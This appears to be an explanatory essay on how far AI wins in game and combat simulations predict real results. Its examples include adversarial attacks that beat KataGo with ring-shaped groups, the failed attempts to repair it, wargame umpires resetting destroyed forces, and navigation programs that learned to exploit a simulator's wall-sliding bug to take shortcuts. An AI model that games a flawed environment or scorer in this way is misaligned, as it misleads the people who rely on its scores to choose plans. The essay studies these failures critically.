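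The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points and captures the whole group at once. KataGo has many chances to save the group but plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

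More thinking time helped KataGo only partly. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

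KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse games. They missed the weakness because the ring is a bad plan against anyone who defends properly, so strong players have no reason to try it. Self-play failed to expose it for the same reason, and also because both sides are copies of KataGo and misjudge the ring in the same way. When neither copy exploits the mistake, training doesn't correct it.

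A win rate averages over the positions that a given set of opponents reaches. Suppose ordinary play leads to a fatal ring in one game in 100,000. A program could easily win 1,000 games in a row, and a statistician would correctly put its loss rate against those opponents below about 0.3 per cent. But the program would lose nearly every game against an adversary that can steer almost every game towards a ring.

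The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary, so their strengths also form a circle. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such circles to become rarer near the top of a game. This one includes a program far stronger than any human, which makes it less likely that great skill alone will remove them.

Researchers can also find such weaknesses by looking at a program's moves instead of its results. In Nim, a children's game of taking matchsticks, mathematicians know the best move in every position, so researchers can check each of the program's choices. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that learning from patterns was not enough to master even this simple game. Nobody has a full list of correct moves for Go, let alone war.

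### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, it began to win again, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The repaired KataGo of May 2024 lost 56 per cent of games to a newly trained adversary, even when it examined 65,536 positions a move. They also found a different trap, in which an earlier version gave away two stones for no reason and lost the game as a result.

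As their next defence, they spent nine rounds training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat the adversary. The final version of KataGo rarely lost to the attacks it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, used another variety of ring and won 81 per cent of games at a moderate setting. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo's training on one variety helped little with the next.

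Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this caused trouble with large groups. They built a strong Go program on a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. That left self-play as a likely cause of the weakness, since a program that trains against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

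The defences gave some protection. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games at the moderate setting won only 4 per cent when the same program examined 4,096 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. They think that training against enough attacks might protect a Go program completely. The difficulty was finding enough of them, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

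### Open challenges and hired opponents

In 2019, OpenAI tried another way of finding weaknesses by inviting the public to play against OpenAI Five, its system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions. It had learned mostly by playing against its current self, with about a fifth of its games against older versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it over four days, and that it won 99.4 per cent of them.

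OpenAI Five lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Those teams may have been very strong, or they may have found a tactic that worked and used it again. The average win rate of 99.4 per cent doesn't show which, and it includes thousands of games by teams that had no time to learn anything. Organisers of open contests, such as the Marine Corps' current Mindgame tournament, could help by reporting how often people beat the AI in their first, fifth and twentieth games.

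DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into the training of AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how the main programs trained in a league that also contained "exploiters". These were trained to find flaws in other programs, so that the main programs would have to fix them, and didn't need to be good at the game in general. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. However, it played that test anonymously online, so its opponents had little chance to study it between games, as Niemeijer could study Ataraxos.

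### Seven players who cannot talk

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, shows what can happen when the two-player guarantee no longer applies. Seven players write orders in secret and reveal them together. All armies are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, and a player who can't get a neighbour's help will struggle. In the version without communication, players can show their intentions only through their moves.

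*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., Facebook AI Research, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the version of Diplomacy without negotiation entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA was better than the best humans. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of a program that had learned from human games averaged less than a seventh of the points, the share it would get if all the players were equally good. One copy of that program playing against six DORAs did even worse.

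Each program did badly among the other kind, so neither was simply stronger. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the game has several equilibria and that DORA had learned one that doesn't fit with human play, much as driving on the left doesn't work in a country where everyone else drives on the right. A win rate from games among DORAs would not have revealed this mismatch. Niemeijer's 20 games provide no evidence about this problem, because Stratego has two players with no common interests.

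A later program by much the same team did succeed against people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program by self-play but penalised it for straying too far from human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it ranked first and third. The method also contributed to Cicero, a program that negotiates with the other players in words.

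The fix depended on a large archive of human Diplomacy games. There is no comparable archive of national leaders deciding whether to fight, so a simulated leader has to be based on something else.

### Opponents who change the game

Niemeijer could play however he liked, but he couldn't add a new kind of piece, move twice in a turn, or decide that he cared more about saving his soldiers than his flag. Real enemies do bring new weapons, break rules that everyone expected them to keep, and change their aims during a war. Exploitability doesn't cover these changes, because it compares strategies within one game. The coin-tosser in Merrow is safe against every mixture of bridge and boats, but the calculation leaves out the possibility that Borra drops paratroopers.

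MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* quotes the journalist Jacek Krywk, who points out that negotiations and military conflicts usually lack a board game's fixed rules and clear winners. The Ataraxos team replies that the gap is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. Human planners also simplify, and a strategy that is hard to exploit in a good model is worth having. But it doesn't protect against what the model leaves out, and an enemy has every reason to look for those omissions.

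A simulated enemy is also a model of people, and few evaluators check how closely it resembles them. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that language models make poor substitutes for human players. She is writing about matrix games, where players argue for what their actions would achieve and a facilitator judges the arguments. She says people bring grudges, loyalties and bad memories to the game and care about survival, while a language model has no grudge against the facilitator and draws on more information than even a well-informed expert. She reports that wargame designers who tried language models as players in experiments found that the models made the games less realistic.

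Cohen doubts that language models will ever play these games as professionals do. Her evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since designers could give a simulated minister a grudge or a limited memory and then compare the results with human games. The Diplomacy work suggests that training on human decisions can help a great deal. Still, her objection is a good reason to require a comparison with human games before counting a win over a simulated minister as evidence about a real one.

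How much it matters whether a simulated opponent thinks like a person depends on the kind of conflict. In a pure duel it hardly matters, as long as the opponent is strong and inventive. Ataraxos learned from copies of itself and still beat the world's best human. A border crisis is different, because Aldia and Borra both want Merrow but may also both want to avoid a wider war. A program that has learned to signal restraint to copies of itself may use signals that a human general would misread, just as DORA's moves made little sense to human-like players.

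Developers can try to prepare a system for adapting opponents by training it against more varied ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing trained programs and training new opponents to beat them. Programs that had trained in a league, or against a growing collection of opponents, were harder to exploit. However, human players could still beat the programs fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

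Training can also vary the game itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MAESTRO, which varies the opponent and the surroundings together so that a program practises against difficult combinations. It also presents MADRID, a quick way to search for situations in which a finished program plays badly. A wargame designer could similarly vary the number of boats, the range of the guns and Borra's goals from one game to the next.

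This would make a win rate more informative, since a system that wins across many such variations depends less on any one of them. It would protect Aldia against more or faster boats if the variations included them, but paratroopers would still be a surprise unless someone had thought to add them.

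## How are combat simulations checked against real wars?

Varying the boats and guns in the Merrow game helps only if the simulator models their effects accurately. Armed forces worried about simulator errors long before they had AI, and they have a routine for finding them.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Defense Department's current rules, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), require three checks on any simulation that supports its decisions. Verification means checking that a program matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is official certification that the program is acceptable for that use.

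Suppose the designers of the Merrow simulator specify that a brigade needs two hours to cross the bridge. Verification should catch a typing mistake that lets it cross in 20 minutes. If the program correctly uses two hours but a real brigade under fire needs six, the program will pass verification, and validation should find the fault. An official might then accredit the simulator for teaching cadets to plan a river crossing, but not for deciding whether to go to war.

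A model's validity depends on its use, because every model leaves things out and the question determines which omissions matter. The Merrow simulator could be accurate about marching times but useless for predicting whether Borra's government would give up after losing a brigade. Calling it "validated" means little without saying for what use, so the department wants users to write down the class of problem, how they will apply the model and what kind of output they need.

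An AI system can easily take a simulator outside its validated use. A program that searches thousands of plans may settle on one that sends tanks through a marsh where nobody checked the simulated speeds, while officers who test three conventional plans stay close to the situations the validators had in mind. The Department of Defense's manual for weapons testing, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), forbids accreditation until testers have validated a model for the range of conditions in which they will use it. If the same rule applied to AI-written plans, testers would have to check the simulator again under the conditions found in the plans it ranks highest.

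The simulated enemy needs validation too, and the Department of Defense gives its Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on validating foreign forces. A win rate against a simulated Chinese fleet therefore depends partly on how much American intelligence agencies know about the real one.

### How modellers test a model

The quickest test is to ask experienced people whether the model and its results look right, which modellers call face validation. The retired officer whose simulated lorries drove through mountains found his error in much this way. But the answer depends on who the experts are and how closely they look, as a validation specialist complains in *Face Validation* (2019), from the Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles to improve combat models. The specialist had never seen a written report of such a review. Experts also judge by experience, so they can help least with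 plans that no army has tried, which an AI system may well propose.

Sensitivity analysis means changing a simulation's inputs and seeing how much the results change. If doubling the range of Borra's guns hardly affects who holds Merrow, nobody needs to measure the range precisely. The method shows which inputs matter, but not whether their values are correct.

Checking a combat model can also expose strange behaviour in the model itself. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models* (1991), James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, studied simple models in which a side retreats once the odds against it pass a fixed threshold. Tiny changes in the inputs could reverse the outcome, and giving a side more troops could make it lose. Their colleague Hodges wrote in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991) that modellers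 who decided real combat is chaotic too would have to either establish that as a fact about combat or change their beliefs to suit the model.

Another test is to simulate a past battle and compare the results with the records. According to an article on the Dupuy Institute's website, a combat model is valid only if it consistently reproduces the winner, casualty rate and speed of advance in a number of historical battles.

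In a 1997 article that the Dupuy Institute has reprinted, Christopher Lawrence described testing a model called the TNDM against battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later wars. His team ran each battle twice. In the first run, both sides had the same "combat effectiveness value", a number for how well troops fight. The team used the result to work out what the value should have been, then ran the battle again with only that change. The first run is the fairer test of how well the model forecasts, because a planner can't know the corrected value until the battle is over.

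Modellers who know how a battle ended can adjust a model until it agrees, perhaps without noticing that they are doing so. They can't do this when they predict an event that hasn't happened yet. Under the manual for weapons testing, testers routinely predict the result of a live test, run the test and then refine the model. This works for a missile because they can fire it repeatedly under different conditions, but nobody can fight repeated wars over Merrow to test a model.

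Even a model that passed every test might be wrong. False models can also make correct predictions, so agreement with the facts supports a model without proving it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, used this argument to show that nobody can fully validate a model of an open natural system, one that outside influences can always affect. The same limit applies to combat simulations, because wars are at least as open to outside influences as natural systems are.

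### Lanchester's square law

A very simple model of combat shows how much can depend on one input. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered battles in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Let A and B be the numbers of Aldian and Borran soldiers still fighting. If each Aldian puts *a* Borrans out of action per hour and each Borran puts *b* Aldians out of action, then

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

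Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, which means that the quantity

aA² − bB²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, Aldia wins a fight to the finish, and if it is negative, Borra does. This is the square law: numbers count squared, while effectiveness per soldier counts only once.

Suppose 1,000 Aldians fight 800 Borrans who are equally effective. The quantity is proportional to 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, which is 600², so Aldia wins and keeps 600 soldiers. For Borra to win, each of its soldiers must be more than (1,000/800)² ≈ 1.56 times as effective as an Aldian. The law itself leaves nothing to chance, but a simulator could make each casualty a random event that happens at the same average rate. The approximate results are:

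| Borran effectiveness relative to Aldian | Result under the square law | Aldia's win rate with random casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Aldia wins, 600 left | 100% |
| 1.3 | Aldia wins, 410 left | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | Aldia wins, 200 left | 77% |
| 1.6 | Borra wins, 122 left | 33% |
| 1.8 | Borra wins, 291 left | under 1% |

An analyst who sets the ratio at 1.3 will report near-certain victory for Aldia, and one who sets it at 1.8 will report near-certain defeat. If the analyst knows only that the ratio lies between 1.2 and 2.0, with every value equally likely, Aldia's chance of winning is about 45 per cent.

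The relative effectiveness of two armies is hard to know before a battle. The best-known fit of Lanchester's square law to a real battle is J. H. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), about the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in 1945. Engel had daily figures for American losses. With the values he chose for the two sides' effectiveness rates, the calculated number of American troops stayed close to the recorded number each day. Under those rates, each Japanese soldier, fighting from tunnels and bunkers, was about five times as effective as each American.

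The fit is impressive but is weaker evidence than it seems. Engel had no daily figures for Japanese losses, so he could check only one side of the battle in detail. He also worked out the rates from the battle itself, so a planner in January 1945 would have had to guess the factor of five.

Later studies of bigger battles found weaker fits. For *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined daily records from Kursk, the huge German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, and from the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. They found that various Lanchester-type formulas fitted about equally well, and that none of the basic ones, including the square law, fitted Kursk very well. Earlier researchers had each found a different best formula for the Ardennes. When several formulas fit past battles about equally well,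 simulator designers can't use those battles to choose between them, even though the formulas may predict different results for the next battle.

### A base of sand

In 1989 a group of scientists who had all built and used military models met at RAND to discuss what was wrong with them. Two of them, Davis and Blumenthal, made the case publicly in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991). They argued that many combat models stood "on a base of sand", and that the Defense Department, while depending on such models more and more, was enthusiastic about faster computers and networked games but took far too little interest in whether the models were right.

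Many large wargames gave too little weight to surprise, speed and flank attacks, so officers wrongly learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. Some games divided the map into hexagons with average terrain, and officers learned that they couldn't get through regions that real troops could cross. Western modellers limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what their own armies thought reasonable, although Soviet planners aimed to go faster. An AI system trained in one of these games would learn the same false lessons, probably more thoroughly.

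Organisations also accepted models for poor reasons. They might approve a new one because it gave the same answers as the old one in less time, or because its results matched the most senior officer's impressions. Studies could contradict each other without anyone asking why. In 1989 NATO wanted to know how many divisions it needed to cover its front, however small the enemy force became, and analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45.

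Davis and Blumenthal traced this to several causes that reinforced one another, including weak theories and standards, software problems and communities of specialists who didn't talk to each other. The deepest cause was the lack of a real military science, in which researchers would test theories of combat against history, experiments and careful interviews with experienced officers. Nobody was in charge of creating such a science. Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science that would pay for this research, publish comparisons between models and encourage rivals to challenge them.

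They did not want this office to certify models centrally. They thought that the people running a study were the ones who could judge whether a model suited it, and that a central authority would invite bureaucratic mischief. They even disliked the word "validation", because it suggests more certainty than the subject allows. In their view, a combat model should help people organise what they know and what they are unsure of, and explore possibilities, rather than serve as an "answer machine".

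They also observe that the raw ratio of numbers historically had no relation to who won a battle, which is directly relevant to the square law. The data made sense only after analysts allowed for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. But the values of some of these factors may be unknown until the fighting is over, so a model can describe past battles well and still be unreliable for the next one.

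The GAO, the audit office of Congress, had made a similar complaint in 1980, when it described the scientific understanding of conventional war as relatively primitive. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a 1975 appeal by John Stockfisch of RAND to move many talented people from building models to empirical research, and revives the base-of-sand criticism. The Dupuy Institute reports that three authors partly answered that criticism the following year in *Phalanx*, a journal of military operations research.

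The department's current validation rules address some of the criticism by requiring users to document a model's assumptions and limits. But the evidence needed to check models is still lacking, because wars between large modern armies are rare and the weapons change between them.

Davis and Blumenthal also saw more reason to worry as models spread. Small teams of good analysts knew the weak points of their own models and worked around them, but people who use a model as a black box are far more likely to make serious errors. An AI system that receives only scores from a simulator is also using it as a black box. It can't tell a good tactic from one that exploits a fault in the program, because both raise the score.

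### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

Davis and Blumenthal revised their paper in February 1991, during the Gulf War. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on the Iraqi army in Kuwait, most of the models available to analysts dealt almost entirely with defense.

Several people outside the government published forecasts of American casualties. In *War with Iraq: What Price Victory?* (December 1990), Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a mathematical model of ground combat to estimate roughly 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,000 dead. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who relied more on a general argument about the two armies, predicted in the *Chicago Tribune* in January that fewer than 1,000 Americans would die. Iraqi and friendly fire ended up killing about 150 Americans and wounding fewer than 500. When the fighting stopped,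 the *Tribune* ran a column headed "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time", which the Dupuy Institute cites alongside both forecasts.

Even the low end of Epstein's casualty range was about five times too high. But he and Mearsheimer both expected the United States to win, so both forecasts would have counted as correct if they had been scored only on who won, as a win rate is. A simulator can likewise predict the right winner and still be wrong about casualties by a factor of five or more, and expected casualties may decide whether a government goes to war.

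One war is a small sample, and a reasonable forecast can miss when a war goes unusually well. But Mearsheimer's upper limit was correct, so a forecaster could do better at the time without the detailed calculation. Much depended on how well Iraqi troops would fight, which an attrition model has to take as an input.

### Uses for a model that nobody has validated

*Is it you or your model talking?*, a well-known 1992 RAND report by Hodges and Dewar, distinguishes models that can predict from those that can't and discusses what analysts can properly conclude from a model.

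They argued that a model can be trusted to predict only if the situation it represents meets four conditions. People must be able to observe and measure the situation. Its structure must stay constant over time, and it must also hold steady when conditions outside the model change. There must be ample data for testing predictions. The motion of the planets meets all four conditions. War fails at least three, because its structure changes as armies adopt new weapons, omitted factors such as morale can decide the outcome, and there are few similar wars to test against. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, likewise found validation fairly straightforward only where modellers have settled theories and reliable data.

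Readers can ask the question in the 1992 report's title of any analyst who presents a model's results. The model's output is evidence if the model has passed tests of prediction. Otherwise, the conclusion rests on the analyst's own knowledge and argument, and the analyst should say so instead of relying on the computer to make it seem authoritative.

Such a model can still be useful. Hodges had listed six legitimate uses the year before, and Hodges and Dewar included similar ones and added a seventh, helping people in an organisation to communicate. Each use needs its own check, and most of the checks don't involve comparing the model with reality. These are the six, with examples that mostly come from Hodges:

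| Use | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of data | A display of where an air force's broken and spare parts are | Whether the figures are correct |
| Running an automatic system | Traffic signals that rely on a crude model of traffic | Whether traffic really flows better |
| Arguing from an easier or harder case | Rejecting a weapon that fails even in a simulation kinder than combat | Whether the simulation really is kinder |
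| Prompting ideas | A surprising result that sends an analyst to look for evidence | How many good ideas it yields for the money |
| Illustrating an idea | An architect's scale model | Whether other evidence supports the idea |
| Training | A practice enemy with unrealistic advantages | Whether trainees learn the intended behaviour |

The most useful argument for interpreting win rates relies on knowing whether the simulation is easier or harder than real combat. A RAND researcher used this argument to defend JANUS, a combat simulation in which weapons always work as advertised. If a new weapon does badly even there, it would do worse in real combat, so the army can reject it. The army learns little from a good result, because the weapon may not work as advertised in real combat.

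The same reasoning applies to plans. Suppose everyone agrees that the Merrow simulator moves brigades over the bridge too easily. A plan that depends on crossing is probably bad if it wins only 20 per cent of its games, but if it wins 90 per cent, it may be good or may just benefit from the error. A high win rate is strong evidence that a plan is good if the plan is known to face harder conditions in the simulator than it would in the real world. It is difficult to know in which direction a simulator errs, and Hodges warns that this gets harder as models become more complicated, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can follow.

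Hodges scorned the claim that unvalidated models give "insight". A model shows only what follows from its assumptions, and the analyst still has to find out whether those are true. Hodges joked that researchers who wanted ideas could instead pay his 15-year-old nephew to write invented numbers on blank charts, then throw away the charts they couldn't explain and keep the rest. Language models strengthen his point because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any chart. A good explanation of why a plan won in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that it would win elsewhere.

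### When umpires restore destroyed forces

Umpires can change the result of a wargame after the simulator or the dice have produced it. The most notorious case is Japan's rehearsal for the battle of Midway, part of a game of its coming operations that the navy played aboard the battleship *Yamato* in early May 1942 under Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki. *Midway* (1955), by the Japanese officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, describes what happened in the game when American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, acting as an umpire, threw dice and scored nine hits, which sank two carriers. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so that only one sank, and later put that carrier back into the game for the next operation. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

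Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was defensible, because in the real battle planes based on Midway scored no hits on the Japanese carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. During the game, Ugaki had asked what the fleet would do if American carriers appeared while its own planes were away attacking the island, and he had received a vague answer. His question was more valuable than the game's count of sunken ships, but the planners made little use of it.

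Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise that combined simulation with live troops, cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping. He struck first, using missiles and small boats, and sank a simulated aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The organisers then restored the sunken ships to the simulation and continued the exercise.

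General William Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, had a practical reason for refloating the ships: airborne troops and marines were waiting to practise landings, and ending after a few days would have wasted their time. But the organisers then also restricted Red, for instance by forbidding it to shoot at aircraft carrying troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red in protest, objecting that the exercise could no longer test the new ideas about warfare it was meant to test. Micah Zenko reports in *Millennium Challenge* (2015) that the command conceded in its own final report that the restrictions had ended up scripting the outcome. Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to continue the training, but the American win should not have been treated as support for the new ideas, because the restrictions on Red made the test unfair.

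Organisers made a similar reset during Combined Resolve, an exercise in Bavaria in the spring of 2026. About 3,500 American troops took part, mostly from an armoured brigade, and drone operators from Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis, reinforced the opposing side. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report in which American officials said the Ukrainians had "eliminated" the brigade. Dust from heavy vehicles gave away their positions. Vehicles "died" so quickly that the organisers had to return them as fresh formations to keep the exercise running, according to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026).

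Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, disputes that the Americans were routed in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. His company hid its vehicles in heavy woods, spread them out and crossed steep gullies to avoid the tracks that the drones were watching. It still lost tanks and other armoured vehicles. From the sixth day, the Ukrainians worked alongside his soldiers and showed them how to use drones. Watson has an interest in defending his unit, but *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026) also reports that the Americans did better after they improved their concealment and dispersal.

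The count of destroyed vehicles also depended on a scoring rule. Kurs' *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany* explains that observers counted a hit when a drone merely hovered over a vehicle or approached it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that in real combat most small attack drones never reached their target, and most of those that hit armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. The exercise was good evidence that the drones could find the brigade, but weaker evidence of how many vehicles it would have lost.

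Bringing the vehicles back made sense for training, because soldiers who "die" on the first morning and miss the rest of the exercise learn nothing about hiding from drones. Watson's company evidently learned a lot. Hodges described the same trade-off at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The resident practice enemy there is more skilled than a normal opponent and knows the ground, so it exploits every mistake visiting brigades make. This trains them well, but a brigade may lose there because of the enemy's unrealistic advantages and not because of faults in army doctrine.

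A reset harms the evidence only if someone counts the play after it as part of the original game. Suppose Aldia won 70 of 100 Merrow games, but in 20 of the 100 the umpire restored its destroyed brigades on day four, and Aldia won 15 of those. It won only 55 games without help. It might have recovered unaided in a few of the reset games, but an accurate report would put its win rate much nearer 55 per cent than 70. The organisers could record the position at each reset, count the game as finished there and treat the rest as a separate exercise. Play after the reset can still show, for example, whether Aldia could have held the town if its brigades had survived.

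### Should a wargame predict anything?

Many wargame designers would say that checking games against real wars misses the purpose of their work. Peter Perla argued in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) that a game's value lies in the decisions people make and the reasons they give for them. Different players would make different decisions, so a single game can't forecast a war. On this view, a game should lead players to raise questions like Ugaki's about the American carriers, and it can do that even if its dice don't match real combat odds.

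Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said that students at the Naval War College had wargamed a conflict with Japan in so many ways that nothing in the real war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks near its end. His remark is a good reason to play many games, but it isn't evidence that they could predict the war, because if officers imagine enough different wars, one of them is likely to resemble what happens. To count as a forecast, a game would have had to show in advance which of those wars was coming.

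The opposite view is that a game which predicts nothing can't help anyone choose. A navy that buys more submarines because they did well in a wargame is predicting that they would do well in a war, even if the report on the game warns that wargames don't predict. On this view, combat models should have to reproduce historical battles, because there is little reason to trust a model about future wars if it gets past ones wrong.

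The two sides are partly talking about different products. A seminar game that alerts planners to a danger is useful even if the danger never comes. A win rate is only a number, without the new questions or player reasoning that a seminar game can provide. Anyone who offers it as a reason to follow a plan is predicting that the plan would do better than the alternatives in a real war. A simulator can be wrong about how many soldiers would die and still rank two plans correctly. But trusting the ranking requires evidence that the simulator's errors don't favour one of the plans, and for most combat simulators nobody has collected that evidence.

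## How well do simulator scores predict results outside the simulator?

Roboticists can collect the evidence that combat modellers lack by running the same control program many times on both a simulated robot and a real one, then comparing the scores. They call the difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

Simulated scores can differ from real results and still identify the best program. Suppose programs A, B and C succeed at 90, 80 and 70 per cent of simulated tasks, and at 60, 50 and 40 per cent of real ones. Every simulated score is 30 points too high, but a buyer who picks the program with the highest one still gets the best program. If the real rates were instead 20, 55 and 50 per cent, the same buyer would get the worst program.

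### Measuring the agreement

Researchers usually report a correlation between simulated and real scores. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the rankings, so it equals 1 if the simulator puts every program in the right order. If a buyer picks the simulator's top program out of three and it turns out to be the worst, the Spearman correlation is −0.5, provided the simulator put the other two in the right order.

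Neither number shows how much a wrong choice would cost. It does little harm to confuse two programs that are almost equally good, so many recent studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each program, researchers look at the others that the simulator wrongly puts above or below it, and note the largest difference in real success rate. MMRV is the average of these differences:

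MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

where n is the number of programs and R is a program's real success rate. With real rates of 20, 55 and 50 per cent, the largest differences are 35, 35 and 30 points, so MMRV is 0.33. With real rates of 50, 55 and 20 per cent, the simulator confuses only A and B, which are five points apart, and MMRV is 0.03.

The correlation between simulator scores and real results also depends on how much the tested programs differ in quality. Suppose a simulator's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of five points. If the programs' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of only three points, the same errors will reduce the correlation to about 3/√(3² + 5²) = 0.51. A commander choosing between several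 competent plans is closer to the second case, so a high correlation across a mixture of good and hopeless plans would be little help.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs in a laboratory room and in a digital copy of it. Each program used camera images to drive a small wheeled robot around cardboard obstacles to a given point. The researchers scanned the room in three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat, a widely used simulator. Each program made the same five trips three times in each layout, for a total of 405 real trips and 405 simulated ones. The real trips took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

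The first comparison used essentially the same settings as a 2019 competition held entirely in the Habitat simulator. Nearly all the programs reached the goal almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. On a score that also rewarded short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order.

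Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games, while a real robot has bump sensors and stops. Programs trained in the simulator learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, even if the line went through the wall, so it recorded some routes as shorter than any possible route.

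Turning sliding off raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the score that rewarded short routes. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five. With sliding on, one program that had trained with sliding scored 0.80 in the simulator, and the program that did best in reality scored 0.81. Their real scores were 0.61 and 0.74. With sliding off, they scored 0.64 and 0.70 in the simulator.

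Making the simulator more realistic did not always improve its predictions. Real motors never turn a robot by exactly the angle requested, and the researchers had a model of these errors based on measurements. But the simulator predicted best with the motor errors switched off, perhaps because the model didn't match conditions in that room.

The improved figures are probably a little optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the best, so the optimizer's curse applies, and they tested it on the same nine programs in the same room. With only nine programs, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact correlation, because the researchers could see the robots sliding. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also disabled sliding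 for this reason.

In a wargame, the equivalent of sliding along walls would be sending supply lorries straight through mountains.

### Robot simulators in 2025 and 2026

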